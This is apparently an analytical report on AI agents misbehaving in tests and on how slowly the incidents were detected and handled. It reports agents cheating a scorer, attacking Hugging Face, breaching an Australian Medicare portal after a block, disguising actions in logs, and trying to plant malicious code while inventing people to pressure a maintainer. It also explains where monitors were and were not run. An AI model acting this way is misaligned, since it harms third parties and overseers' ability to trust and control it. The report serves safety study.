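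Two of these investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, read over a thousand transcripts, and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. They did not examine the events in training or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own reports.

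### Readings that nobody took

Much of the information that could have prevented the attack already existed. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. A list of tasks that no model had ever solved would have been a simple warning of where agents might start to cheat.

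Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Many of the agents had already obtained the required answers by cheating, but they believed the software would check how they got them. Their days of hacking gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the software did not make that check.

Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one of the main model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the computing environment had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned a reward. The company had stored this evidence but had not looked for the pattern in time.

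OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It had concentrated them on internal products and its main training runs, which it considered the highest risk. The supervisor's model was therefore also wrong about where trouble would begin, since OpenAI expected it where models had access to sensitive systems and it began in a sandbox.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and a known attack is easier to catch. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

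Accounts differ somewhat on whether agents could corrupt the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both may be true if the monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators read. Either way, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and wrote little about misleading people.

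### The Medicare portal and the British tests

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When an Australian government website blocked the agent from some information, it got around the restriction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it entered the system behind a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical records.

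OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while investigating misaligned activity by its models. It took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible, by emailing a public mailbox. Five days after that, the agency passed the information to Australia's signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra. OpenAI failed to read the evidence of the breach during the first 54 days, but for the next 30 it already knew about the breach and only had to report it.

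The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

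Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how likely each model is to take such actions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible by the permitted route, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

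STPA was designed to explain accidents like the British one, in which no component failed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and no agent escaped its sandbox. The fault was in AISI's assumptions about the models it supervised. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Detection was also slow, as general security monitoring noticed the activity only after about three days. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

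### What delay costs

The cases differ most in how long each part of the loop took. The last column below shows how much a capability would grow over the whole delay if it doubled every four months.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to action | Main failure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | 14 days | 40 days until OpenAI took the service offline | Supervisor's model, then intervention | 36% |
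| Hugging Face intrusion | 8 days | 1 day until OpenAI stopped the tests | Reading | 5% |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days until OpenAI notified the agency | Reading, then delay | 61% |
| AISI's tests | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | Supervisor's model | 2% |

The growth follows from a simple formula. If a capability doubles every four months, then after t months it is

2^(t/4)

times as great. A response that takes two months therefore acts on a system √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the one the supervisor measured. The formula applies to a company's newest model, since the weights of a model already in use stay fixed. It also needs a capability with a unit, such as METR's time horizon.

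A supervisor can allow for growth between tests and responses by setting the limit lower. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs two more to put safeguards in place. A test result can be five months old when the safeguards take effect. If the capability doubles every four months, it may have grown by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, in that time. A company that thinks a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous therefore has to start responding at about 17 hours. The margin should be wider still because progress comes in jumps when new models arrive.

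Capability growth between models is a problem for thresholds, but during an incident the agents' own speed matters more. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. An eight-day delay is far too long at that speed, however slowly models improve.

OpenAI has since sped up its monitoring and response. Detectors that read a model's activations check every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the spread through Hugging Face's systems. The monitoring uses roughly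 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

The 30-minute rule also means that staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it and did not think they had one. This change is probably a bigger improvement than the extra speed, because the June alarm came two weeks before the attack.

### Incidents missing from the record

These cases are all known because somebody noticed them, often by luck. OpenAI's investigation started from an alert about its own network, which the agents had attacked separately. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of its part in the intrusion. AISI's alarm came from one agent using a network that hides the source of internet traffic. In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a testing organisation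 other than AISI had found further incidents from July. AISI is now searching its past tests for others.

The record is also biased towards tests with safeguards turned off, where people look hardest. OpenAI found that its models' propensity to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt of its public product. But the public product runs far more often. If 1% of 10,000 test runs led to an attack, there would be 100 incidents. At a hundredth of that rate, a million similar tasks in ordinary use would also produce 100. The true number is probably lower because ordinary users rarely set impossible hacking tasks, but it can't be determined from the published cases.

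To estimate how many incidents they miss, companies could borrow a method biologists use to count animals. Two teams would search the same logs independently. If one found 20 incidents, the other found 15, and 10 appeared on both lists, then the second team would have found half of the first team's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, the total would be about 30, and the two teams together would have found 25 and missed about 5. The estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for both teams to spot, for example because the agents had left no trace in the logs.
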